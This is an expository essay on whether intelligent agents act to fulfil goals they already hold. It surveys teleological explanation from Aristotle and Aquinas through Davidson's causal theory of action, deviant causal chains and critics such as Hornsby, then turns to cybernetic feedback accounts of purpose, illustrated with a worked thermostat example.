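# Do intelligent agents act to fulfil goals they already hold?

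## What it means to explain an action by a goal

People usually explain what an intelligent agent does by naming a goal. If a woman in a warm room opens a window and someone asks her why, she answers that she did it to cool the room. Philosophers call such an explanation teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end, because it explains behaviour by what it is for. Biologists explain the heart in the same way, and historians explain wars. Philosophers have long asked what has to be true of the woman, and of what goes on inside her, for her answer to be correct. Psychologists and neuroscientists now work on parts of this question too.

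A listener who accepts her answer will normally also accept four separate claims. The purpose claim is that an intelligent action's purpose explains it, so she opened the window to make the room cooler. The priority claim is that the agent settles on the goal before starting the action that serves it, so the woman already had the goal of a cooler room when she left her chair. The representation claim is that this goal is a state inside her that represents the cooler room. The causal claim is that this inner state causes her movements and guides them until the window is open. Together, these four claims make up the standard view.

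A goal is any state of affairs or activity that behaviour is directed at, whether or not something inside the agent stands for it, so the word alone doesn't commit anyone to the standard view. Still, that view is close to common sense, and many philosophers accept its causal part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson put into its modern form, as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. James March, who studied how organisations make decisions, called the priority claim the "preexistence of purpose" and listed it among his society's articles of faith. According to the summary of March in the handout *The Technology of Foolishness*, people believe that they start with goals, choose based on them, and can adequately explain what they do only by citing them.

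### Holding one claim without the next

One can accept the purpose claim and reject priority. Suppose the woman gets up because she is restless, walks to the window to look at the street, feels cool air and pushes the sash up. She opens the window to cool the room, but she did not have that goal when she crossed the floor, and she may not have noticed that she was too warm until she felt the air. A defender of priority can reply that crossing the floor and opening the window are two actions, and that the goal came before the second. So the dispute depends partly on how finely we may divide behaviour into actions.

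Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, claims that most of the time organisations act unreflectively, then create problems, threats and opportunities to justify what they did. Goals are part of that justification. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) makes a milder objection to models of rational choice, that goals are unstable and inconsistent. Neither observation applies directly to a single person. Starbuck's pattern also differs from the woman's discovery at the window, because a goal that people make up after the event was never what the action was for, and so the pattern casts doubt on the purpose claim as well as on priority.

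A plant on a window sill shows how a goal can exist before an action without being represented. The plant bends toward the light, and the make-up of its tissues determined that direction before the bending began. Nothing in the plant needs to represent light falling on its leaves. In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, the philosopher Mark Okrent says that plants and simple animals such as wasps act to achieve goals without having beliefs or desires.

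Finally, someone may grant that the woman has a cooler room in mind but deny that this state explains her movement by causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists George Wilson and Scott Sehon among those who hold that explanation by goals does not reduce to explanation by earlier causes.

### Why philosophers put the goal inside the agent

If the four claims are separable, we need to explain why they so often appear together. The main reason is that "to cool the room", taken literally, explains the woman's action by something that does not exist yet. The room becomes cool, if it ever does, after the window opens, and a later event cannot cause her to get out of her chair. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who thought scientists distrust teleology because they take it to mean that future events are "active agents in their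 own realization".

Failure makes the difficulty worse. If the window is stuck, or the air outside is hotter than the air inside, the room never gets cooler, yet "to cool the room" is still the right explanation of why she tugged at the sash. Pruss (2015) makes the general point in a blog post on final causes. When something interferes, there is no success to explain, but the teleological explanation of the attempt still holds, and the interfering cause explains the failure.

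Whatever explains the tug, then, must be present when she tugs, whether or not the room ever cools, and must have some connection with cooling in particular. A representation meets these conditions. Here, a representation is an inner state that stands for something, can do so when the thing is absent, and can be wrong or unfulfilled. A desire for a cooler room is a present state of the woman, so it can act as a cause. It also has conditions of satisfaction, which are whatever would have to happen for it to succeed. In this case, the room would have to become cooler. If the window is stuck, her desire is unsatisfied but is still a desire for a cooler room, which is how the account explains failed actions. If the desire also comes before the movement and produces it, the purpose claim leads to the other three claims.

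Aristotle counted the end, or what something is for, as one of four kinds of cause, along with the matter, the form and the source of change. In his example, health is a cause of a man's walking because he walks for the sake of health. Aristotle applied the same pattern where nobody has a goal in mind: plants grow leaves to shade their fruit, and spiders make webs without inquiry or deliberation. Okrent stresses that, for Aristotle, a natural end need not depend on anyone's ability to represent it. A foetus's development occurs for the sake of the type of organism it produces, even though no one designs that development. Aristotle even wrote that craft does not deliberate. Sattler and Coope (2021) treat this remark as a puzzle in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, since some craftsmen obviously have to deliberate.

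By the thirteenth century, the order of time had become an explicit objection to treating ends as causes. Thomas Aquinas states it at the start of *Man's Ultimate End*, a question in his *Summa Theologiae*. A cause comes before its effect and an end comes last, so an end cannot be a cause. He replies that the end is last in execution but first in the agent's intention, and that it acts as a cause because it is intended. This places the end in a mind. When the agent has no mind that can order things to an end, Aquinas holds that another mind directs it. An arrow tends toward its target because an archer directed it, and in the same way things that lack reason tend toward their ends because God directs them.

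In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza denied that nature acts for ends or that God directs it toward them, but he accepted that people act for ends. He defined the end for which we do something as a desire. When people call habitation the final cause of a house, he argued, they mean only that someone thought of the conveniences of household life and had a desire to build. That desire is "really the efficient cause", the one that produces the house, and it looks like a first cause only because people are generally ignorant of what caused their desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume also distinguished actions from other events as the effects of desires, volitions or acts of will.

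John Locke's account of what determines the will is awkward for the standard view. He at first assumed that the greater good in view determines the will. In the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), he withdrew this and argued that the will is determined by "uneasiness", the mind's discomfort for want of some absent good. One of his reasons is that only the uneasiness is present, and what is absent cannot operate where it is not. He considers the reply that contemplation can bring an absent good before the mind, and answers that the idea remains an object of speculation and does not move the will until the person is uneasy without that good. His example is a drunkard who sees his health and estate wasting away and resolves between bouts to do better, but goes back to the tavern when the habitual thirst returns.

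The drunkard has the better outcome clearly in mind but does not move toward it, so representing an outcome is not sufficient for being moved by it. It may not be necessary either. Locke's uneasiness is always a want of something, but a plain bodily discomfort could get the woman out of her chair without representing a cooler room or anything else. Her movement would then have a present inner cause but, so far, no represented goal.

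The argument from absence rules out the idea that the future room pulls the woman to the window, but it needs two further assumptions to show that she represents a goal. The first is that explaining an action means citing an event or state that produced it, which Wilson and Sehon would reject. The second is that only a state that represents the outcome could connect a present cause with that outcome. The plant on the sill counts against this, because a biologist can explain its bending by the fact that ancestors which bent toward light left more offspring. That cause lies wholly in the past and involves light, but it doesn't represent anything.

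### Direction, representation and intention

Another reason for putting some goals inside the agent doesn't depend on worries about time. Okrent observes that a healthy heart always acts to pump blood, but a healthy lion does not always act to catch buffalo. She will hunt a buffalo one day and ignore the same buffalo on another. Something about the lion must differ between the two days, and on the Aristotelian view that Okrent defends, the difference is a desire. A parallel argument applies to perception. A hunting lion that notices a buffalo upwind will crouch in high grass. The wind and the buffalo cannot explain this on their own, because a lion that failed to notice the buffalo, or misjudged its position, would do something else in the same field. The explanation has to include how things seem to her, which can be mistaken.

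The argument shows that some inner state varies with the hunting, but an empty stomach also varies with it and does not represent a dead buffalo. The case therefore depends more on Okrent's rough test for which agents have states with content. Such agents act in new ways when conditions are new to them, and they respond to their mistakes as mistakes by correcting them. He holds that plants and wasps cannot do this.

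Being directed at an outcome demands less than representing it. On Okrent's account, an agent acts for ends only if most of what it does over time achieves its immediate goals, and a creature that failed too often would die. Any single attempt may still fail or backfire. We can therefore say that the plant is directed at an outcome without assuming that it pictures or wants anything. The woman at the window is directed at a cooler room in this sense, and on the standard view she also represents it. Someone who watches her cross the floor once sees behaviour that fits both descriptions.

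The goal of a piece of behaviour can also differ from the agent's goal. The target of an arrow's flight is the archer's goal, not the arrow's. Aquinas notes that a man acting on another's command need not know the end his action serves. He also says that when a man strokes his beard while thinking hard about something else, the stroking has at most "a sort of imagined end", which his reason did not set. In Aristotle's converse case, a man who is collecting subscriptions for a feast goes somewhere on other business and happens to receive some of the money there. Getting the money was his goal, and going there achieved it, but that was not why he went. So an explanation by goals requires more than that the agent had the goal and the behaviour achieved it.

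Wanting an outcome also differs from intending to bring it about. To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it. Locke remarks that a man might prefer flying to walking, yet nobody would say that he ever wills it. *Of Intention*, another question from Aquinas's *Summa*, distinguishes simply willing to have health from intending it, which is willing to have it through something else. The woman may want a cooler room all afternoon while she goes on reading, but she intends to cool it once she has settled on opening the window as the means.

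### Which claim each position rejects

The main alternatives to the standard view reject different parts of it. Non-causal accounts still explain an action by the agent's purposes, but deny that an inner state causes it. Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Hubert Dreyfus described skilled action that is not guided by a mental representation of a goal. John Dewey described aims that form within an activity, and Daniel Dennett described goals as something an observer attributes to the agent.

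Practice-based accounts concern shared activities with their own standards, such as mathematics or friendship. They dispute the assumption, easy to miss in the window example, that an activity is separate from its end. Aquinas knew of this problem because Aristotle had allowed that some actions are themselves ultimate ends. He answered that the agent must at least will such an action, and that this willing is for the sake of an end.

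| Position | What it denies | The woman at the window |
|---|---|---|
| Non-causal accounts | The causal claim | She opens it to cool the room, and this explanation does not work by citing a cause. |
| Accounts of skill | The representation claim | Her hand finds the latch and lifts it without an inner picture of the result. |
| Pragmatism | The priority claim | Her aim takes shape while she moves about the stuffy room. |
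| Practice-based accounts | That the end is separate from the activity | A poor example for them: a cooler room is a separate result, whereas friends talk for the sake of the friendship they are carrying on. |
| Interpretivism | That goals are inner facts | "She wants to cool the room" is a description that makes sense of her behaviour and helps to predict it. |

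## Desires, beliefs and intentions as causes of action

In the early 1960s, many philosophers would have denied that the woman's desire for a cooler room caused her to open the window. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this debate, they believed that reasons could not cause anything. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mean that the decision caused him to kneel. Donald Davidson did most to overturn this consensus with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He revived causalism, the theory that behaviour is intentional action because the agent's mental states cause it in the right way.

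### What a reason contains

Davidson first argues that a reason explains an action only if it tells us what about the action appealed to the agent. So an agent who acts for a reason must have a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind and believe that his own action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. The woman at the window favours actions that would cool the room, and she believes that opening the window is one of them. She can leave out either half of this reason when she answers the question, because her listener will supply it.

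Davidson's term "pro attitude" covers desires, moral principles, tastes, social conventions and sudden urges, so the favourable attitude behind an action need not be a considered goal. The agent doesn't have to think the action worthwhile either. A man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint may give in to it without ever believing it worth doing.

A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. On his view, these are four descriptions of one action. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. He therefore requires that the primary reason why someone did A, described as d, combine a pro attitude toward actions that have some property with the belief that A, described as d, has that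 property.

The desire in a primary reason is more general than the action it explains. Davidson turns on the light at a precise moment and in a particular way, but indefinitely many other actions would have satisfied the same desire. So if the woman's desire represents a goal, it doesn't have to represent in advance how her arms will move.

### Larry's two reasons

Davidson adds, as a separate thesis, that the primary reason for an action is its cause. His main argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason.

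The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both at Gus's. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make the trip sensible, but suppose Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda. Philosophers call the problem of explaining this difference Davidson's Challenge. Davidson's answer is that the desire for a haircut, together with the belief about Gus's, caused Larry to go, and the desire for soda did not.

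The example is powerful because it holds fixed most of what a non-causal explanation would normally cite. Larry has the same desires and beliefs, and goes to the same barber's shop, whichever reason moved him. If showing that the trip made sense given his attitudes were enough to explain it, the soda would explain it equally well, even though he didn't go for the soda.

A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's opponents, held that we explain why a driver raises his arm by describing the action more fully, as signalling a turn, and by placing it among the rules and circumstances of driving. Davidson agrees that reasons give us new descriptions of actions. But a driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and then raise his arm to wave to a friend. The circumstances show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not whether he raised it for that reason.

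Agents can also be wrong about why they acted. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely say he did it to spare Charles pain when the other motive caused him to act. If he can be mistaken about this, something other than the justification he would offer must determine which reason he acted on.

Davidson recommended the causal account "failing a satisfactory alternative", and did not claim to have proved that only causation could make the difference between having a reason and acting for it. Some opponents of the account now offer an alternative based on what the agent would have done if one of the reasons had been missing. To answer Davidson's argument, they still have to explain how saying that Larry went *because* he wanted a haircut differs from saying that he went *and* wanted a haircut.

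### Logical ties and missing laws

Melden's central argument against causalism was that causes and effects must be logically independent, as Hume had held, whereas reasons and actions are not. A driver does not count as intentionally signalling unless he wanted or intended to signal. Davidson replied that logical relations hold between descriptions, while causation holds between the things described. We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn and the exposure to the sun are still two different things. Any causal statement can be turned into a logical truth in this way. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", and the statement "the cause of B caused B" is trivially true, but A still caused B.

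This reply removes the objection but raises the worry that desires explain actions only trivially, as solubility explains why something dissolves. If wanting to turn on the light just meant being disposed to do whatever one believes will turn it on, citing the desire would tell us little about why someone flipped the switch. Davidson answers that we can identify a desire in other ways, such as through feelings, and that the person who has it usually knows about it without checking what he does.

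H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré raised a different difficulty. Ordinary causal statements seem to imply generalisations, but saying that a man did something because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson accepts that no strict law connects reasons with actions, and he doesn't think that we could refine our rough generalisations into one. But he holds that a causal statement requires only that some law cover the two events under some description, which need not be the one used in the statement. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. No law of nature relates events reported on page 5 to events reported on page 13, and meteorologists would not look for a law about catastrophes either. For reasons and actions, the descriptions covered by a law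 may be neurological or physical.

On this version of causalism, Larry's desire for a haircut causes his trip, but the law underlying that causal relation may not mention haircuts or desires. Critics such as Jaegwon Kim have objected that what the desire represents then seems to make no difference to what he does. Davidson later replied that causation relates events however we describe them, so it makes no sense to ask whether an event is a cause only "as" a physical event. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why a state that represents a haircut should so reliably produce trips to the barber. A defender of the standard view needs to explain this, since on that view the goal guides the behaviour.

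### Why causalists added intentions

In 1963, Davidson thought that desires and beliefs were enough to explain action. He argued that when we say James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we use the word "intention" to describe his churchgoing more fully, not to name a further state of James. Davidson later decided this was wrong, because someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, so there is no action for the word to describe. He came to regard intending as the basic notion, on which acting with an intention depends.

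The philosopher David Velleman gave the revised theory its usual formulation and called it "the standard story of action". An agent's desire for an end and belief that an action is a means to it together cause an intention to take that action, and the intention causes the agent's body to move. The woman wants a cooler room and believes that opening the window will cool it. This desire and belief cause her to intend to open the window, and her intention causes her arms to move. Told in this order, the story includes both the priority claim and the causal claim.

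Michael Bratman has given the fullest argument for treating intention as a separate step between desire and action. Unlike a desire, an intention settles what to do and lets the agent plan later actions around that decision. Suppose someone can take one vacation and finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable. He could go on deliberating indefinitely. Once he forms the intention to go to Daytona Beach, he stops deliberating and can book a hotel and decide how long to stay.

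The vacation example also counts against Davidson's proposal, made after 1963, that an intention is an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable. The traveller intends to go to Daytona Beach, though he has not judged it more desirable than Poughkeepsie. His intention must also be fairly stable to be useful, since he would have no reason to book a hotel if he expected to change his mind. It also commits him to the means, so something has gone wrong with his intention if he never arranges to get there.

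### Searle's two kinds of intention

Bratman's cases concern what people intend to do later. In *Intentionality* (1983), John Searle distinguished these prior intentions from intentions-in-action. An agent forms a prior intention before acting and might express it by saying "I am going to open the window". She has an intention-in-action while acting and might express it by saying "I am opening the window". Searle held that every intentional action includes an intention-in-action but that many have no prior intention. A man may suddenly hit someone, or get up and pace about the room while thinking over a problem, without first forming an intention to do so.

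On Searle's analysis, the intention-in-action causes the bodily movement, and the two together make up the action. If there was a prior intention, it causes the whole action. Both intentions have unusual conditions of satisfaction, because each must help bring about what it represents. If a woman intends to raise her arm and somebody else lifts it first, her arm goes up but she has not carried out her intention.

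Searle used a case from William James to show that an intention-in-action is distinct from the movement. A doctor asks a patient with no feeling in his arm to close his eyes and raise the arm, while holding it down. When the patient opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that it hasn't moved. Searle says that the patient had an intention-in-action without the movement it should have caused. The case supports the existence of a state that can occur without movement, but it is less clear that the patient's state represents a goal in any rich sense. Hubert Dreyfus disputed that intentions-in-action represent goals in skilled action.

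### The climber who lets go

Causalism says that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", and Davidson showed how hard it is to say what that means. He described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. The climber knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the belief and desire so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They would rationalise letting go, and they cause it, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of route from desire to movement a deviant causal chain.

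A causal chain can also become deviant after the agent's bodily movement. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed a promising repair, which requires the outcome to roughly follow the agent's plan. The shooter's plan did not include a stampede. This repair does not obviously work for the climber, because he made exactly the movement he would have chosen to satisfy his desire.

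Mele has suggested that an action is intentional only if some mental event, such as forming the intention to perform it, is its proximate cause. The climber never forms an intention to let go, so his letting go fails this test. If he did form the intention, but was so shocked at himself that his grip failed before he started to carry it out, his agitation would come between the intention and the movement, and the test would exclude this case as well. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between intention and movement in every ordinary action. A causalist has to explain why these steps are compatible with acting intentionally when the agitation is not, and it would be circular to answer that they are the steps by which people act intentionally.

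Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look at whether the movement is sensitive to circumstances. A man who was letting go on purpose would open his fingers differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would change what he was doing if he noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not adjust in either case. This explains what is wrong with agitation as an intermediate step, which the appeal to proximate causes did not. The account is harder to apply to a movement like snapping one's fingers, which may be over before any correction is possible. The sensitivity then has to lie in how the agent prepared the movement. Philosophers also disagree about cases in which the sensitivity comes from someone else. If a scientist read the climber's intentions and worked his muscles to match, the climber's hands would respond to every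 change in the rope, but it is not obvious that the climber would be the one letting go.

Harry Frankfurt argued against causalists in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it happens, not because of what happened before it. He compared this to a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car moves under his guidance because he is ready to intervene. Kieran Setiya, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, combines this idea with causalism. He holds that when someone performs a basic action intentionally, his desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". The climber's desire does not meet this condition, because it sets off his agitation but then does nothing further to control his hands.

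It is debatable whether guidance repairs causalism or replaces it. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to defend causal theories against deviant chains and start from the intuition that control identifies agency. The coasting driver seems to support him, since nothing in the driver's mind is making the car move. A causalist can reply that the driver's readiness is itself causal, because his intention to stay on the road would cause him to turn the wheel if the car drifted toward the ditch. The disagreement is then partly about whether a mental state that would have led to a correction, had one been needed, counts as a cause of what happened.

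Philosophers still do not agree on a solution to the problem of deviance, and non-causal theories may have parallel problems. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it, but he remained a causalist. His position is defensible. The climber example shows that a movement caused by a desire and a belief is not always an intentional action, so intentional action cannot be defined that way. But Larry's desire for a haircut could still be among the causes of his trip.

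### Whether the agent drops out

Velleman, who named the standard story, thought that it would leave something out even if philosophers found the right kind of causal chain. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference and getting angrier as they talk, until they part as enemies. He later realises that his grievances had hardened, without his noticing, into a resolution to end the friendship. His desires caused the resolution and the resolution caused his sharp words, but it seems to him that the resolution, not he, ended the friendship. Hornsby's essay *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman describing the problem as that "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". His own solution is to add another motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which plays the agent's role.

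Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, argues that no additional mental state could help. She begins with people who do something intentionally without moving. One lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed, and another decides against a chocolate and keeps her hand where it is. We explain what they do by their beliefs and desires, as we explain any action, but there is no bodily movement for those attitudes to cause. The same explanation can apply whether or not the person moves. If a woman spoils a show to take revenge on the producer, her desire for revenge explains what she did whether she drugged the leading performer or failed to turn up.

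Hornsby concludes that someone who says "she did it because she wanted revenge" is describing a person, not reporting that one item inside her caused another. She thinks that philosophers who look only at states and events leave out anyone who can do things. Her example is Hume, who traced voluntary movement back through muscles and nerves to "animal spirits" and concluded that we have power only over those spirits, not over our limbs. On Hornsby's view, people cause the results of their actions. Someone who puts a cup on the table causes the cup to be there, and nobody can say what her action was without mentioning that result.

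Causalists have a good reply to part of this. Davidson used the word "action" for anything an agent does intentionally, including intentional omissions, and a desire for quiet can cause someone to stay in her chair while the telephone rings. The telephone example does refute Smith's definition, which Hornsby quotes, of actions as bodily movements caused by a desire and a belief. Davidson also denies that we must be victims of whatever causes our actions. Some causes have no agent behind them, including the agent's own reasons. When the woman's desire causes her to open the window, this is part of what it is for her to open it, and the desire does not replace her as the agent.

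Hornsby would answer that this still takes for granted the woman's capacity to move her arms, which a list of states and events does not describe. This is a serious objection to reducing agency to causal relations among states and events. It is a weaker objection to linking goals with causes, because Hornsby accepts that explanations by desire are causal. But she rejects the standard view's version of the causal claim, which treats the desire as a separate thing inside the agent that produces a movement.

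### Actions that express emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse, in "Arational Actions" (1991), objected to the other half of the primary reason, the belief. Her examples include a woman who, in a moment of hatred, gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy, and a man who rolls in his dead wife's clothes out of grief. Both act intentionally but without any further aim. The woman doesn't believe that she is hurting her enemy. Hursthouse argued that no suitable belief explains what the agents saw as good in such actions, and that they would not have acted this way if they were not feeling the emotion.

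Davidson had already discussed some actions that people explain by an emotion. Claustrophobia explains why a man leaves a cocktail party because we know that people want to escape what they fear, and a jealous poisoner may believe that he is harming his rival. But these people have a further end, so their cases don't help explain the photograph case. Davidson's more helpful suggestion is that someone who says he acted "for no reason" may mean that he had no reason besides wanting to do it. The grieving man would then have a pro attitude toward rolling in the clothes and a belief that this is what he is doing.

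This reply keeps the form of the theory, but it makes the belief almost empty, because practically anyone who does something intentionally believes that he is doing it. It also conflicts with Davidson's requirement that a reason explain what appealed to the agent about the action. The man's grief explains this, but his wanting to roll in her clothes does not. The causal part of the theory is easier to defend, since Hursthouse herself describes the emotion as responsible for the action. Her examples mainly challenge the view that every intentional action aims at a result beyond itself. If a goal can be an activity, the man's goal is to roll in the clothes.

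### How much priority causalism needs

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson wrote that the agent's attitudes are "prior to and separate from the action", and are therefore suited to be its cause. His 1963 paper gives a more flexible account. Melden had challenged causalists to find the event that causes a driver to raise his arm to signal a turn, given that wanting to arrive safely is a standing condition and not an event. Davidson answered that the driver noticed his turn coming up and signalled at that moment. He added that in any continuing activity, such as driving or swimming the Hellespont, fairly stable purposes direct the whole, while the agent adjusts what he does in response to new information. Such a purpose operates throughout the activity, and it helps explain the action because it shapes each stage.

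The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes causalists as explaining action by mental states that are its "causal antecedents, or concomitants". Searle's intention-in-action is a concomitant. If a cause has to come before its effect, the intention may have to begin slightly before the movement, but it still does not come before the action, because Searle treats it as part of the action. On Davidson's view, the action is the bodily movement, and the state that causes it can precede it by a fraction of a second. Neither view implies that the woman had already decided to cool the room when she left her chair.

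If she got up only because she was restless, a causalist can say that she begins to want a cooler room when she feels the air, and that this desire causes and guides her as she pushes the sash from then on. The purpose, representation and causal claims are then all true of what she does at the window.

Priority has much better support where people plan. Nobody can explain the traveller's hotel booking without supposing he had already settled on Daytona Beach. Even here, some philosophers, including Michael Thompson, think the line between intending and acting is largely arbitrary. Someone who decides to make an omelette checks the ingredients, buys milk, melts butter and breaks eggs, and all these steps can count as phases of making it. If the action already includes the trip to the shop, part of what looked like a prior intention belongs to an action in progress. Other philosophers defend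 the distinction, and it seems odd to say that someone who has only thought about making an omelette is already making one.

Causalists can also loosen their requirements for how an agent represents a goal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that many human actions are habitual, impulsive or automatic, and are not caused by intentions whose content could be put into a sentence. Some researchers therefore propose that agents can represent goals in motor, perceptual or map-like formats. Frankfurt went further and applied the idea of guidance to a spider moving its legs, without crediting it with human-like intentions. Guidance supports the claim that agents represent their goals only if there is further evidence that the guiding state represents an outcome. The causalist still needs the agent to have a state that is directed at the goal, in whatever format, and that affects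 the behaviour while it is happening.

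## Goals as stored targets in control systems and planners

Davidson did not explain why a state that represents a haircut so reliably produces trips to the barber. In the mid-twentieth century, engineers and psychologists partly answered this question by describing machines and programs that store a target, compare it with the present situation and act on the difference. If a person's goal works this way, what it represents affects what the person does.

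For decades, psychologists puzzled over how people and animals reach the same end by different means. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* recounts how William James, in 1890, compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If a card is placed in front of the magnet, the filings press against it, but Romeo will climb or go round a wall that stands between him and Juliet. James called this a fixed end and varying means. Laboratory rats also vary their movements to reach an end. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, trained rats to swim through a maze to food, then installed a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run they did as well as before, although wading takes quite different movements. The rats had learned where the food was rather than a fixed series of movements. However, Tolman never produced an explicit model of how an animal could vary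 its movements and still arrive at the same place.

### Purpose defined by feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between their present state and a goal. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

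In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition that puts the object in "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other thing or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship it moves toward. A clock has no such condition because its movement, though orderly, has no end point. A gun has none either, because it can be fired at random.

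In negative feedback, the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. A snake that strikes at a frog acts purposefully but not teleologically in this sense, because the strike is too fast for the snake to adjust it to the frog's movements. The paper blurs this distinction by adding that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses, and that the snake needs a signal from the frog only to start its strike.

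An error signal exists before the correction it produces, so it avoids the old worry about future causes. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also claims that purposefulness is independent of causality altogether. Nahas finds this unnecessarily radical and traces it to the paper's method of studying an object's inputs and outputs without its internal structure. The paper therefore defines purpose without mentioning anything inside the agent, even though it helped to give goals a mechanism.

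Its remarks on human action are harder to reconcile with that method. When someone decides to carry a glass of water to her mouth, the paper says, she selects a purpose and the movements follow automatically, without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. The paper calls this purpose "a physiological fact", which suggests that it is somewhere in her nervous system.

### A heater with a target of 20 degrees

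Suppose a heater has a thermometer and a target of 20 degrees, and the room is at 12. At each step, the heater subtracts the room's temperature from 20 and supplies enough heat to remove half the difference:

new temperature = old temperature + ½ × (20 − old temperature)

The first error is 8 degrees, so the room warms by 4 degrees, to 16. The next error is 4 degrees, so the room warms to 18, and then to 19. The error halves at every step, so the temperature approaches 20 without reaching it. If somebody opens a door and the room drops from 19 to 14, the same rule takes it to 17 and then to 18.5, without a separate instruction for open doors.

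A controller can also correct too much. Suppose it can both heat and cool a room, its target is 20 degrees, and each step changes the temperature by two and a half times the error. The room then goes from 12 degrees to 32, then to 2, then to 47. Rosenblueth and his co-authors saw a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The tremor is good evidence that reaching depends on continual correction, but weaker evidence that the patient's brain represents the outcome.

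The heater's goal is its set point, the stored value of 20. Two faults show that this can differ from the temperature the room reaches. If the room loses 2 degrees at every step, it goes from 12 to 14, 15 and 15.5, and settles at 16, where the heater adds as much warmth as the room loses. If there is no leak but the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the room settles at 17, where the reading is 20 and the heater registers no error. The set point is 20 in both cases. The second case also illustrates Yin's claim, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. The heater controls its thermometer reading, so it brings the room to 20 only if that reading is accurate.

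### Looking for matches that are not there

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "signals from the goal" must direct the behaviour at some time. A torpedo that follows a ship's noise receives such signals, but a heater set to 20 degrees can't, because a room at 20 degrees doesn't yet exist. The heater senses only the room's current temperature, and can detect an error only by comparing it with a stored number.

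The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), and Israel Scheffler took up the criticism in 1959. They objected that behaviour can have a goal even when the object sought is missing. A man can search his kitchen for matches when there are none in the house. His behaviour clearly has a goal, but there are no matches for him to be correlated with or to send him signals. The psychologist Ralph Barton Perry had noticed the problem in 1918. According to Nahas, Perry pointed out that a creature hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin and can go on hunting even if there is no pin nearby. The same problem affects one of the 1943 paper's own examples, in which a cat chasing a mouse runs toward the place where the mouse will be, because there is no mouse there yet to send a signal.

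Taylor also thought that the definition was too broad. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January would count as purposeful, because its movement would have reached a final condition correlated with an event. So would a roulette wheel weighted on one side. In a reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that the weighted wheel was purposeful, and still insisted that we should recognise purpose from the act and not from the structure of the thing performing it. The reply is consistent, but a definition that covers a weighted wheel does little to explain what is special about the man in the kitchen.

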